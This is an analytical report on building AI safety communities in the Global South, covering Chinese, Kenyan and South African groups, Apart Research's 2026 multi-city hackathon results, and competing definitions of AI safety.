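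Chinese scientists avoid much of this problem. CnAISDA's leading figures include Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Professors in Brazil warned newcomers that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult, but it would be difficult to say that to someone of Yao's standing. A Chinese official who has a poor meeting with a student group can still hear the same concern from someone they have known for years, so a bad first impression should do less harm in China than in a country without such people.

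Their position also limits them. China Media Project argues that the Party's aims for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain individual scientists and companies. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backs CnAISDA mostly to take part in global discussions. If so, CnAISDA's experts may find it easier to propose an international standard than to ask for a Chinese model to be delayed. Zhou Bowen has a more specific conflict of interest, since the standards group he chairs may write rules for models his own laboratory develops.

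Foreigners also need to know how freely Chinese developers can report bad news. Colville found that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of internal safety tests. Chinese law requires them to report serious security incidents to the authorities but not to the public (American federal law does not guarantee public disclosure either). Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but later removed the list from its website and said that future findings would go through state databases.

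## Kenya and South Africa: working through universities and governments

AI safety field-builders in Kenya and South Africa have relied on universities, lawyers and a few interested officials, whereas advocates in China could turn to famous scientists whom officials already knew. Neither Kenya nor South Africa is likely to join the race to build advanced AI. It is less clear how much the programmes benefit their host countries, or whether ministries have taken any notice.

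### The ILINA Program

The ILINA Program, in Nairobi, trains talented young Africans to research catastrophic risks, mainly those from AI. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law at Strathmore University in Nairobi and at Harvard, and is now a doctoral student at Cambridge. He is also an affiliate of LawAI, an institute that researches AI law, according to its page *Cecil Abungu*. He can therefore talk to Kenyan lawyers as one of them and ask researchers in an established centre to criticise ILINA's work.

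By early 2024 ILINA had run a seminar and a fellowship for two years. That year's seminar lasted about 12 weeks, in person in Nairobi or online for students elsewhere in Africa. Fellows attended the seminar, then spent three months on a research project with a mentor, for which ILINA paid them $3,500. They could also choose animal welfare or pandemics as their subject. The 2026 programme offered governance and technical tracks, according to *Junior Research Fellowship*, a notice on an effective altruism website.

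ILINA's best-known research concerns countries that don't build advanced AI. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) considers what part Global South countries could play in preventing a global catastrophe from AI. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same countries and was published by a Canadian think tank.

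ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a list of suggested topics, continues this work. The topics include how these governments can influence AI development, how existing legal standards could help prevent a catastrophe, and how to make the governments more concerned about existential risk. The last topic assumes that they should be more concerned, so a fellow who starts from it is unlikely to discover that a ministry with few staff has good reasons to deal with other problems first.

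Former participants have gone on to programmes including a research fellowship at GovAI. Brookings (2025) introduced Grace Chege, a junior research scholar at ILINA, as the contributor representing Africa at its event on AI safety and the Global Majority. This was an unusual opportunity for a junior researcher, and it suggests that the organisers could find few Africans working on the subject.

The ILINA Program claims a "creditable record" of helping Africans into top fellowships and AI governance organisations but gives no numbers, whereas Condor Camp published percentages.

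ILINA made this claim in a 2026 appeal on Manifund, where it asked donors to fund a $12,000 stipend for each fellow and travel to conferences. The stipend is more than three times what fellows received in 2024, and ILINA wanted it to match what similar fellowships pay. Better pay should help keep able graduates who support relatives, the people Araujo thought the field was losing. The appeal was still $79,950 short of its goal, and that amount would cover six stipends and some travel.

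### A volunteer course across East Africa

In 2025, volunteers ran AI Safety East Africa's courses on technical AI safety and governance, and the group's co-founders paid the costs. In its funding appeal on Manifund, the group reports more than 150 applications from the region. It admitted 40 learners because it did not have enough volunteers to teach more, and 22 of them finished.

Some learners then began research projects that the group considers promising, but the projects stalled because nobody had the time or money to help finish them. The group asked for between $500 and $5,000, which is less than half of one ILINA stipend. With $500 it would keep its communication tools and administration going, and with $5,000 it would also fund small research grants, workshops and work on the unfinished projects.

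A donor could reasonably give $5,000 to find out whether the projects are any good. But the budget includes no salary, and the group mainly lacks people with time to supervise. A grant might pay for another short period of volunteer work and leave the group with the same problem a year later. The group says it may become inactive without funding. That would waste the enthusiasm of its community of just over 100 people, and the group's name might discourage others from starting a new one for a while, as 80,000 Hours found elsewhere.

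### A global fellowship in Cape Town

AI Safety South Africa has been more successful at raising money. Under its earlier name, AI Safety Cape Town, it was the local partner for Condor's South African camp. It has run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. Its director, Leo Hyams, led a team of four that completed four paid tasks for the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

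From January to April 2026 the group ran a research fellowship on cooperative AI, with the University of Cape Town (UCT) as a partner. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work with people and each other, and what can go wrong when many of them interact. More than 1,000 people applied, and the organisers accepted 10. One project tested whether AI agents can faithfully represent people's views in a group discussion. Another measured whether an agent can tell when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents.

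According to AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the fellowship aimed to train researchers for African universities and give African talent a way into the field. It also aimed to make Cape Town a global centre for AI safety, cheaper than Britain or the United States and open to foreigners who struggle to get visas for those countries.

The second aim shaped the choice of fellows. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funded the programme and oversaw its research, says they came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, so at least six of the ten places went to people from outside Africa. Local applicants had to compete with people from Oxford and Stanford. Open competition probably raised the standard of the research, but it also made it harder for a promising student in Cape Town to get a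 place. All eight mentors the foundation names work outside Africa.

More of the money stayed in South Africa. Each fellow cost about $20,500, of which 46% was the stipend. Roughly another third went on costs such as accommodation, meals, office space and research managers' salaries, which the organisers would mostly have paid in South Africa. One of those managers, Claude Formanek, is a doctoral student at UCT, so at least one local researcher gained experience of supervising others.

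The fellows also met other South African researchers. On 27 March the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University held a workshop with AI Safety South Africa on AI safety, cooperative AI and governance. More than 80 guests came to the closing presentations at UCT, compared with 15 at AI Safety South Africa's *Community Update & Lightning Talks* (2025), an evening for its own members. A global fellowship evidently attracts local people who would not come to an ordinary meeting. It matters more whether they come back afterwards, which attendance at a single event can't show.

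The organisers' experience is probably the most lasting local benefit. A second international programme has already chosen Cape Town, where *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* advertises three months of research from November 2026. If the fellows mostly leave when their stipends end, South Africa will have gained a capable host but only a few researchers. A follow-up after a year could record how many fellows work at African institutions and how many South Africans found safety work through the events.

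UCT's own teaching may do more for local students. On 28 September 2025 the university and the Global Center on AI Governance launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which aims to bring African priorities into the global debate, according to TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025). The University of Cape Town's *About the Hub* describes plans for two honours-level courses on AI safety, workshops in which participants try to make models misbehave, and a curriculum for African policymakers. An honours course reaches students already at the university and can continue after a grant runs out.

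### What local hosts can vouch for

A university gives a new group credibility as well as rooms. Officials who have never heard of AI Safety South Africa will know UCT. They can also ask Jonathan Shock, an associate professor of mathematics who directs the university's AI Initiative, whether a claim about AI is sound. Shock's reputation would suffer if the group were incompetent, so his willingness to appear with it is some evidence that it is competent. The student group in Rio had no professor to advise officials or vouch for it.

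Lawyers also help, because policies and bills need wording that a ministry can use. Strathmore's centre for intellectual property and information technology law, CIPIT, has trained two groups of regulators and officials in a four-month fellowship on AI policy, so they know whom to ask about a draft. CIPIT says it had a "significant role" in developing Kenya's national AI strategy, which is plausible given how much contact it has with officials.

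Officials can do the same for one another across borders. Kenya joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, and was the only African member, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represented it. Kenya joined before AI Safety East Africa taught its first course.

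In December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role as coordinator. Kenya was still one of the ten members when the network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators.

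Membership lets Kenya see how better-funded governments test AI and comment on their methods. Kenya's own contribution is harder to find. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) highlights three papers by members, from Singapore, Canada and France. The French paper might be the most useful to Kenya because it covers what evaluators should do first when they lack time, computing power and expertise.

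Kenya takes part in these meetings but needs more people who can do the testing. South Africa has some people with those skills, but it is not a member of the network. AI Safety South Africa won a British government grant of $134,000 for research on how to evaluate models. It already cooperates with ILINA, and a Kenyan delegation could draw on its work.

### The envoy in New Delhi

The two groups held a roundtable on safe and trusted AI in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, with Thigo and Shock on the panel. Thigo told the organisers their work was important because African governments lacked people with the necessary skills. He said his public-sector colleagues thought AI meant ChatGPT and were not thinking about safety. This was a good first meeting with a senior official for a small field-building group.

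However, Thigo did not take up ILINA's research subject. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), which includes a transcript, he wanted to "redefine what existential risk for Africa on AI means". He was concerned about threats to democracy and social harmony, dependence on foreign systems, and companies that take African data and keep the profits outside Africa. He thought a few scientists should study AI systems that escape control, but he put the chance of an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa at about zero.

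This is a poor argument for ignoring catastrophic risks, because a disaster that starts elsewhere can still reach Africa. A pandemic engineered with an AI model in another country would still kill Kenyans. The argument works better as a guide to what Kenyan officials should do this year, since they can help protect the next election from disinformation but have little influence over a laboratory in California. Shock took a similar view, though he called loss of control extremely important to study. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) also separates immediate risks from remote ones.

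Thigo suggested that governments could demand safety benchmarks and audits before buying AI systems, since AI companies want African customers. Kenya alone is a small customer, which may be why he begged African countries to stop competing with each other. A joint requirement could serve both sets of concerns by covering errors in Swahili as well as help with biological weapons. It would also answer part of ILINA's question about what governments in the Global South can do.

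An influential guest therefore brings his own agenda as well as credibility. ILINA can now say that the president's envoy has taken its work seriously, but the roundtable's audience also heard him play down the risks that ILINA worries about most. The organisers might have avoided this by inviting someone less senior who agreed with them, but they would have learned much less about how the Kenyan government thinks.

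### When to approach a ministry

Araujo advised founders to train people first and approach senior officials last. ILINA and AI Safety South Africa more or less did this, since both had taught students and produced research before the roundtable. Other field-builders argue that delay wastes a rare opportunity. They say that where few people write to the government about AI, a single well-argued submission can shape how a ministry sees the risks, and writing one does not require a large budget or an office in the capital.

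Many groups already advise Kenya's government on AI. Work on the national strategy began in April 2024 and involved a steering committee, workshops, interviews and a public call for comments, according to CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*. When the government drafted a separate AI policy in 2026, CIPESA, a regional digital-rights organisation, sent the drafting committee a detailed submission calling for stronger protection of human rights (Kambua 2026, *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*). CIPESA also noticed that the draft proposed a new AI law although the Senate was already considering a similar bill, according to CADE's *CIPESA calls for stronger safeguards in Kenya's draft AI policy*. A newcomer would need to know Kenyan AI policy equally well to be useful.

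There is much less competition on catastrophic risk. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements by African governments, along with the strategies of twelve countries and the African Union, and describes governments as enthusiastic about adopting AI but less attentive to safety. A submission on advanced AI might therefore be the only one a ministry receives.

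It might not find a receptive reader. Liz Orembo, who serves on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, already knows the subject. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) calls worries about deceptive or uncontrollable models legitimate, but argues that international efforts neglect the harm done by ordinary systems, such as credit scoring that excludes informal workers. An author who assumed that the committee had never heard of loss of control would make the bad first impression that Araujo feared.

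AI companies are also competing for officials' attention. Thigo opened talks with Anthropic in June 2026, and in September Kenya signed a declaration with the company that covers skills, research, public services, and AI safety and evaluation. iAfrica's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026) notes that neither side announced any funding or timetable. If the work goes ahead, it could give Kenyan institutions more practical experience of testing than a volunteer course can. But a developer would then help train the people who judge its products, so the government would benefit from advisers who don't depend on that company.

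No public evidence shows that ILINA, AI Safety East Africa or AI Safety South Africa has changed the text of a policy in either country. Kenya's strategy calls for AI risk and safety mechanisms, according to the OECD, but the group that claims a significant role in the strategy is CIPIT. One of the other three may still have had some influence, since private advice often leaves no trace. But nobody has yet shown in either country that a single submission can have the effect its supporters hope for.

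South Africa's experience suggests another reason for caution. The government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public two months to comment. News24 then discovered that several of the academic journals the draft cited did not exist. CNA's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* quotes the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, as saying that the most plausible explanation was AI-generated citations that nobody had properly checked. He withdrew the draft on 26 April, just over two weeks after it was published (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*), so anyone who had started early on a careful response had to put it aside.

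The Cabinet had approved that draft, so references still need to be checked even when a prestigious institution is involved. Malatsi said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy and promised consequences for those responsible. A ministry can write another draft after such an embarrassment, but officials might never again listen to a volunteer group that sent them a submission with invented sources.

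The new draft is also an opportunity to argue for AI safety rules. The withdrawn text included a principle of intergenerational equity, meaning that AI should serve the well-being of both current and future generations, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). In Brazil, Araujo had found it hard to argue from the interests of future generations. If the new draft keeps this principle, a South African lawyer could cite it to propose a specific duty, such as reporting serious AI incidents. ILINA asked its fellows to look for this sort of legal argument.

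Sending a written comment on a published draft is much safer than the early meetings Araujo warned against. The government has asked for comments, experienced people can check the text first, and officials will probably forget an unremarkable comment. A group with a competent lawyer and a specific proposal therefore has little reason to wait years before commenting.

Kenya's next opportunity may come soon, through public participation in its AI policy. An official told a meeting at Daystar University in Nairobi that this would begin once senior officials had approved the draft, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*. The university's vice-chancellor warned that a hall full of people who knew nothing about AI would give only "obvious answers". AI Safety East Africa's Kenyan graduates have at least studied the subject, and they could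 take part even if their research projects remain unfinished.

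## Seventeen cities in one weekend: the 2026 Global South hackathon

On 19–21 June 2026, Apart Research held an AI safety hackathon in 17 cities across Latin America, Africa and Asia, while other teams took part online. The aim was "bringing the Global South into AI safety", according to *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Apart Research's invitation to the site in Da Nang, Vietnam. Many participants had never done AI safety research, and one local organiser had never been to a hackathon. In 2023, by contrast, Araujo had recommended a small course that its organiser does not advertise widely at first.

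### The case for growing fast

Supporters of rapid growth worry most about running out of time. A cautious founder might spend two years teaching courses, and in that time AI could change a great deal and her government may choose its rules and advisers. 80,000 Hours points out that many people already worry about AI, so she also has less need to prepare her audience.

Countries that wait also risk letting others decide what counts as safe. Orembo describes a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, where a Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that the places with most of the AI infrastructure also produce most of the evidence about its risks. A government can question that evidence much more easily if it has researchers who can run their own tests.

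Money is another reason to hurry. Coefficient Giving's staff write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few people can find and check projects for them. A group that already exists when the money arrives can apply for it. But an understaffed funder will struggle to check on a new group in a country its staff don't know.

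Coefficient has also published a general argument for recruiting, Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). It starts from what people in the field call the multiplier effect. Someone who takes a little time to persuade an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has nearly doubled her own lifetime contribution. Bergal works on the team that funds such efforts and gave away over $150 million in 2025.

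The argument works only if careers are fairly easy to influence. Bergal's main evidence is the Coefficient survey that 80,000 Hours also cites. In 2023 her team asked 329 people to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without giving them a list. A quarter named a university group, 20% 80,000 Hours and 12% an effective altruism conference. Bergal adds that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved, and that some university students do too, so recruiting them makes sense even if very powerful AI is only a few years away.

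She claims that programmes and events can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good. She suspects that meeting others at the same stage makes people take a career change seriously. If she is right, the student group in Rio that put off its hackathon for fear of running it badly should have gone ahead.

Bergal's evidence comes from rather different places, though. She describes nine people who now work on AI risk, at least five of whom studied at Harvard, Oxford or Cambridge. Several met a future employer or colleague at a retreat or workshop, and one thinks he owes his job to a conversation with the head of a research organisation. A student in Lusaka who spends a weekend with other beginners may be encouraged but won't meet a future employer there. Bergal also expects good results from "thoughtful, high-context individuals", and a first-time organiser in a new country usually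 lacks that context.

One reader of the essay objected that perhaps half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, because the systems will improve faster. For that reason, the reader would already put less effort into recruiting beginners. Another reader replied that most of the value of people in AI safety comes from helping others understand the risks, and that newcomers can use AI tools to make up for missing experience. The first reader agreed that the objection is much weaker for policy and communication, but thought that people who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors.

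This disagreement affects what a new group should teach. If the sceptic is right, spending four years preparing a 19-year-old for interpretability research is unlikely to be worthwhile. A lawyer who spends six months learning what a safety test can and can't prove could be useful to her government whoever is right.

A third reader argued that earlier efforts to recruit people to work on existential risk had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had therefore probably done more harm than good. Bergal answered that the same efforts produced the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks. She also thinks, as Araujo did when he funded WhiteBox, that AI is now too popular for a new programme to speed it up much. Someone from MATS reported that its alumni hold about eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. If small programmes do nearly as well, few of them need to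 worry about helping capabilities more than safety.

### How the weekend worked

Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on technical AI safety, AI security, responsible AI or AI governance. Apart Research provided the platform, prizes and judging, while local organisers found venues, speakers, mentors and participants. In Zambia, Apart's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon Lusaka* invited both newcomers to AI safety and people already building AI systems.

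The teams submitted 216 reports. Apart chose six winners (three from Latin America, two from Asia-Pacific and one from Africa) and gave seven honourable mentions. Some of the cities had hosted an earlier hackathon. Apart Research's *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* lists Ho Chi Minh City, Hanoi, Cape Town and Johannesburg among its sites.

### Bogotá

The organiser of the most successful site, Bogotá, was new to this work. In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Gelves (2026) describes himself as a political scientist with a full-time job who began organising six weeks before the event.

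He received 179 applications for about 40 places. Besides Apart's standard questions, he asked applicants which problem they would work on and how they would start. He gave priority to people who had already engaged with AI safety. He accepted around 60, expecting some to drop out, and 33 came on the Friday. A national election on the Sunday kept some people away. Twenty-five participants submitted a total of 11 reports.

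Two of the 11 reports won and two received honourable mentions. One winner was a dataset and analysis of attacks by Colombian armed groups with modified commercial drones, and the other was a study of which steps in a model's reasoning lead to social bias. The honourable mentions went to a study of why models become worse at refusing harmful requests when they act as agents, and to a test for bias in transitional justice (the legal process for crimes committed during a conflict).

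Gelves concludes that newcomers can produce globally recognised research in a weekend. Most participants were new to AI safety research but already knew something about the subject. Of the 13 who answered a survey beforehand, two had published AI safety work and only two had no exposure to the field. Gelves also says that asking applicants what they want to build predicts submission quality better than credentials do. That may well be true, but he can't tell from this event, because most of the people who gave poor answers were not there to write a report.

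Gelves could do most of the organising himself because AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, did much of the routine work. Claude Code built a website in Spanish and English. Codex found the WhatsApp groups of Colombia's technology communities and drafted a message for each. Automated, personalised emails went to around 50 professors at Bogotá's top universities. This outreach and posts on LinkedIn brought over 3,000 people to the website. The AI tools cost about $330. He spent another $180 on LinkedIn advertisements, which brought one application.

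Automated outreach makes it easier to give many people a bad first impression. A volunteer writing by hand might contact five professors in an evening, while a mistake in an automated message could reach all 50 at once. Gelves mentions no complaints, and most professors will quickly forget an invitation to a hackathon. Approaching ministries this way would be much riskier.

The opening was the worst part of the event. Gelves, who had slept too little, let an early-career volunteer give the introduction without checking the material. The volunteer's AI-generated talk on governance was poorly received, as was a recorded introduction to technical safety. Gelves thinks the two sessions may have reduced attendance for the rest of the weekend.

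This was close to the amateurish first meeting that Araujo feared, and the event's speakers included a former United Nations arms investigator and a co-author of Colombia's ethical framework for AI. The bad start seems to have done little lasting damage. One of the speakers is now discussing a research group with the organisers, and all 16 participants who answered Apart's survey after the event were satisfied. But a weekend event gives an organiser two more days to recover from a bad first hour, while a half-hour meeting with an official leaves no time for that.

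### Mérida and Guadalajara

Mexico's two sites were less selective. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) reports that 106 people registered and 65 attended (44 in Mérida, 18 in Guadalajara and three online). Most were students or people early in their careers, and none had done AI safety research before. They submitted 19 projects.

On the first day, the organisers ran a three-hour practice hackathon and found that many participants had come to build a product. A product team wants something that works well enough to show people, while a research team has to state a claim and look for evidence that could prove it wrong. The mentors had the rest of the weekend to explain the difference, and the organisers think this continued help kept teams from settling for demonstrations.

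Judging by their titles, some of the projects would still interest a company. One tried to make AI invent fewer facts when answering legal questions, an improvement any law firm with a chatbot would want. Others depended on local knowledge, such as a test of whether Mexican regional slang weakens a model's safeguards.

One of the 19 Mexican projects reached the top 20% of all the hackathon's entries, and four reached the top 50%. The organisers call this notable for people with so little experience. An average group of 19 would have had about four projects in the top 20% and nine or ten in the top 50%, so the Mexican teams did clearly worse than average, which is unsurprising because they were all beginners. Apart still chose one of their projects, on protecting the sovereignty of a "middle power" through AI regulation, for its fellowship.

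### Comparing the sites

Gelves published results for all 17 cities, using Apart's internal catalogue. Teams reported their own locations, which may be why the table lists only 14 projects for the two Mexican sites.

| Location | Projects | Projects in the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Bogotá | 11 | 6 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 11 | 4 |
| Cape Town | 14 | 3 |
| Buenos Aires | 7 | 3 |
| São Paulo | 6 | 3 |
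| New Delhi | 21 | 2 |
| Bengaluru | 14 | 2 |
| Johannesburg | 9 | 2 |
| Mérida and Guadalajara | 14 | 1 |
| Seven smaller sites | 22 | 4 |
| **All 17 sites** | **129** | **30** |
| Teams elsewhere | 87 | about 13 |

Together, the sites had 23% of their projects in the top 20%, compared with about 15% for teams elsewhere. Most of this advantage came from Bogotá, and the other sites' share was 20%, which is average. But teams elsewhere took four of the six prizes and more than half the places in the top 10%, with only 40% of the projects. A local site may help an ordinary team finish a decent report, but the best teams evidently didn't need one. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

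Bogotá's result is harder to attribute to luck. Eleven average projects would do this well only about once in 85 attempts, though with 17 sites it is less surprising that one did. Selection is a more likely explanation, because Gelves had turned away two-thirds of his applicants. He also believes his site was the only one with expert mentors available all weekend.

Overall, 31% of projects from Latin American sites ranked in the top 20%, compared with 19% for Africa and 19% for Asia. The Latin American sites may have had better teams or more lenient judges. Gelves recruited judges who were almost all Colombian or based in Colombia, but he does not say whether they scored projects from their own region, other regions or both.

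The number of sign-ups is a poor guide to what a site will produce. Electric Sheep & Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* invitation for Bengaluru lists 81 people as going, and the city produced 14 projects. Da Nang's page lists 16 people who went, and the city produced one project, which reached the top 5%.

These rankings compare the 216 entries only with each other, so they don't show whether the research was any good. A fifth of the entries would be in the top fifth even if all of them were poor. To measure quality, Apart could include a few reports by experienced researchers without telling the judges which they were, or ask outside reviewers how many of the entries they would accept for a conference workshop. Either test would show how far the best newcomers' work is from professional work.

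### Useful research or more noise

Judges' comments help somewhat here, but organisers tend to publish them for the best work. For example, after its earlier hackathon on AI and democracy, Apart published a judge's praise for one project's "great execution and very clear writeup". This shows a team can do good work in a weekend, but not how often that happens.

Later publication is a harder test of hackathon projects. Apart Research's *About* lists more than 60 publications and more than 1,700 projects from over 50 hackathons. Even if every publication had begun at a hackathon, that would be about one for every 28 projects, and the true rate must be lower because Apart also employs its own researchers. At one in 28, the June hackathon would lead to seven or eight publications. This estimate is rough because in November 2025 Apart counted only 485 research reports from 45 hackathons. Either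 its events have grown a lot since then or it now counts projects more broadly.

Fellowships are even rarer per participant. Apart reports more than 100 fellows and 8,700 participants, or roughly one fellow for every 87 people. When Gelves wrote in July, Apart was still choosing which Bogotá teams could continue.

The other reports are unlikely to do much harm, since few people will read them, though they could mislead if a newspaper or ministry took a weekend's work for an established finding. The main drawback is the time experts spend judging them. At six pages each, 216 reports come to nearly 1,300 pages. If two judges each spent half an hour on every report, the judging would take 216 hours, or more than five working weeks. That is a reasonable use of time if it finds a handful of exceptional people nobody had noticed, but it is harder to justify if the same experts could have spent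 those weeks supervising people the field had already found.

Building datasets and test sets suits a weekend better than developing theories. A dataset of drone attacks or a set of test questions in regional Spanish can be useful even if the team analyses it badly, because somebody else can correct and extend it. In 48 hours, beginners are much less likely to produce a sound new theory of why models misbehave.

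Chilean students had already learned this in February 2023, when a new AI safety group at UC Chile in Santiago held what it thought might be South America's first AI safety hackathon. Forty people came in person and ten joined online. More than half of the participants were about to start their first year at university, and 76% of survey respondents had never heard of AI safety. The organisers offered several easier problems alongside two from the AI Alignment Awards, a research contest open at the time. About three-quarters of the teams first chose the contest problems, and most of them quickly got stuck. The teams that placed first and third had run experiments on whether language models are honest.

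### After the weekend

In Bogotá, 14 of the 16 people who answered Apart's survey afterwards said they were trying to move into AI safety. Gelves warns readers to treat this figure with caution. Half of the attendees did not reply, and the survey has the same biases as Condor Camp's. Gelves had also favoured applicants with a prior interest in the field, so some of them were probably already trying to enter it. It is also easy to say you are changing careers after an exciting weekend with new friends, before you have applied for any jobs or seen what they pay.

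Participants' later work is better evidence. Nine of the 16 said they were continuing their project or starting related work, and another five planned to when they had the resources. If Gelves asked them again in December, he would learn how many had kept going without a deadline, free meals or teammates in the same house.

The Chilean hackathon shows how easily an organiser can lose this momentum. Participants said they had become more interested in AI safety and, to a lesser extent, in AI generally. The event was meant to recruit for the group's introductory course, and many were eager to apply. But the organisers opened applications much later than planned, and they admitted that they should have followed up sooner. No Chilean city was among the 17 sites in 2026. There could be many reasons for that, but a community that had grown steadily from 50 participants would have been an obvious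 host.

Follow-up takes time, and few local groups can pay anyone to do it. Gelves says his time limited the Bogotá site more than talent or money did. Since June he has held a reunion picnic, met participants individually and shared openings in a WhatsApp group, all outside his working hours. The whole team in Mexico was unpaid. Montalvo and colleagues list six organisers, 12 speakers, 12 judges, six mentors and six volunteers, so up to 42 people gave their time to support 65 participants.

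The low reported costs therefore leave out most of the work. Bogotá cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee, and Mexico cost about $35 per attendee because universities and a state government lent the venues. If Gelves worked 20 hours a week for six weeks, paying him $15 an hour would have added $1,800 to Bogotá's cost, or about $55 per attendee, and the event would still have been cheap for three days.

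The greater problem is that everything depends on one or two people, who may tire, change jobs or move abroad. AI agents can write the next round of invitations, but they are less useful for noticing that a promising participant has stopped coming or persuading a professor to supervise her. AI Safety East Africa had the same problem when its learners' research projects stalled because no one was there to help finish them.

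Gelves has asked funders to pay him to do this work full time, running regular hackathons and supporting the projects that come out of them. A year's salary would cost several times as much as the June weekend. A funder that has already paid for the weekend has good reason to consider the request, because without an organiser most of those 25 authors will have to continue alone. The funder could start with a six-month grant and renew it if enough of the authors were still doing AI safety work when it ended.

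## African and Global South networks that define AI safety for themselves

At the June hackathon, the Bogotá reports on bias in transitional justice and on refusals by AI agents competed for the same prizes. Many people in the established centres would count only the work on refusals as AI safety.

An organiser in Ibadan helps run courses on AI safety and governance in Nigeria and builds language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin English. When he tells people that he leads AI safety work there, they usually pause politely, and he takes the pause to mean "is that really AI safety?" Several networks in Africa and the Global South now answer that question with their own definitions of AI safety.

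### Two meanings of AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue against the narrow definition of AI safety, which centres on catastrophic risks. They prefer a broad definition that covers all research aimed at preventing or reducing any harm from AI.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the same technical work often serves both purposes. A language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material, so a researcher who learns to filter that text reduces both risks. Experiments are also much easier to do on existing models, but under the narrow definition, researchers must argue that their results will hold for future systems before their work counts as safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that only people who already worry about catastrophe will bother to make that argument,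 which keeps out others whose experiments may be almost identical.

They also fear that a narrow definition lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective rules. They think AI labs should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should consider proposals that never mention catastrophe. Even the broad definition excludes some work, such as research on how AI could improve political representation, because that research aims to do good rather than to prevent harm.

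### Why define it locally

People who agree to count every harm must still decide which harms to look for. In *A new writing series*, the introduction to a set of Brookings commentaries, Okolo (2025) argues that institutions in rich Western countries have largely made that decision for everyone else. She thinks they have often favoured abstract future scenarios over harms that marginalised communities already suffer.

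Okolo's best evidence concerns the tests used to evaluate AI models. Developers often report how well a model does on the American bar exam, and popular benchmarks assume knowledge of American law and politics. She proposes adding the West African school-leaving exam, Brazil's national school exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam.

Speakers in New Delhi in February 2026 gave examples of what such tests might find, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that the local expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking literally means "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency. Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Language Hub, warned that a farming tool with a male voice might increase violence against women in very unequal communities.

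A developer in California would be unlikely to discover either problem alone. Both examples show a need for local testing, but people can support that whichever definition of AI safety they prefer. A country's few experts can also use a local definition to decide what to work on first. Okolo says that discussions of AI safety have focused disproportionately on speculative existential risks, but she doesn't support this with figures on papers, meetings or funding.

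Other writers from these networks want to change how the discussion is framed. Derechos Digitales' *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026) says that trustworthy AI needs democratic oversight and public accountability as well as technical robustness. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* finds that neither existential risk nor "immediate harms" adequately describes what AI may do to the Global South, though it does not dismiss existential risk.

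### The African agenda

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which has 25 authors, gives the most detailed of these local definitions. It treats AI safety as a discussion of significant threats from AI to "the security of both humanity and the environment" and describes ten risks to Africa in three categories.

| Category | Risk | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to democracy and human rights | Ugandan police use facial recognition, and activists fear political surveillance |
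| | Manipulation of public opinion | Deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during Ethiopia's Tigray war |
| | External influence | African countries depend on Chinese and American cloud services |
| | Militarisation, abuse and loss of control | Armed groups could hijack AI-enabled weapons |
| | Cybercrime and financial malpractice | Ghanaian fraudsters use deepfakes of relatives in mobile-money scams |
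| | Harm to women and girls | Abusive deepfakes target women in politics and journalism |
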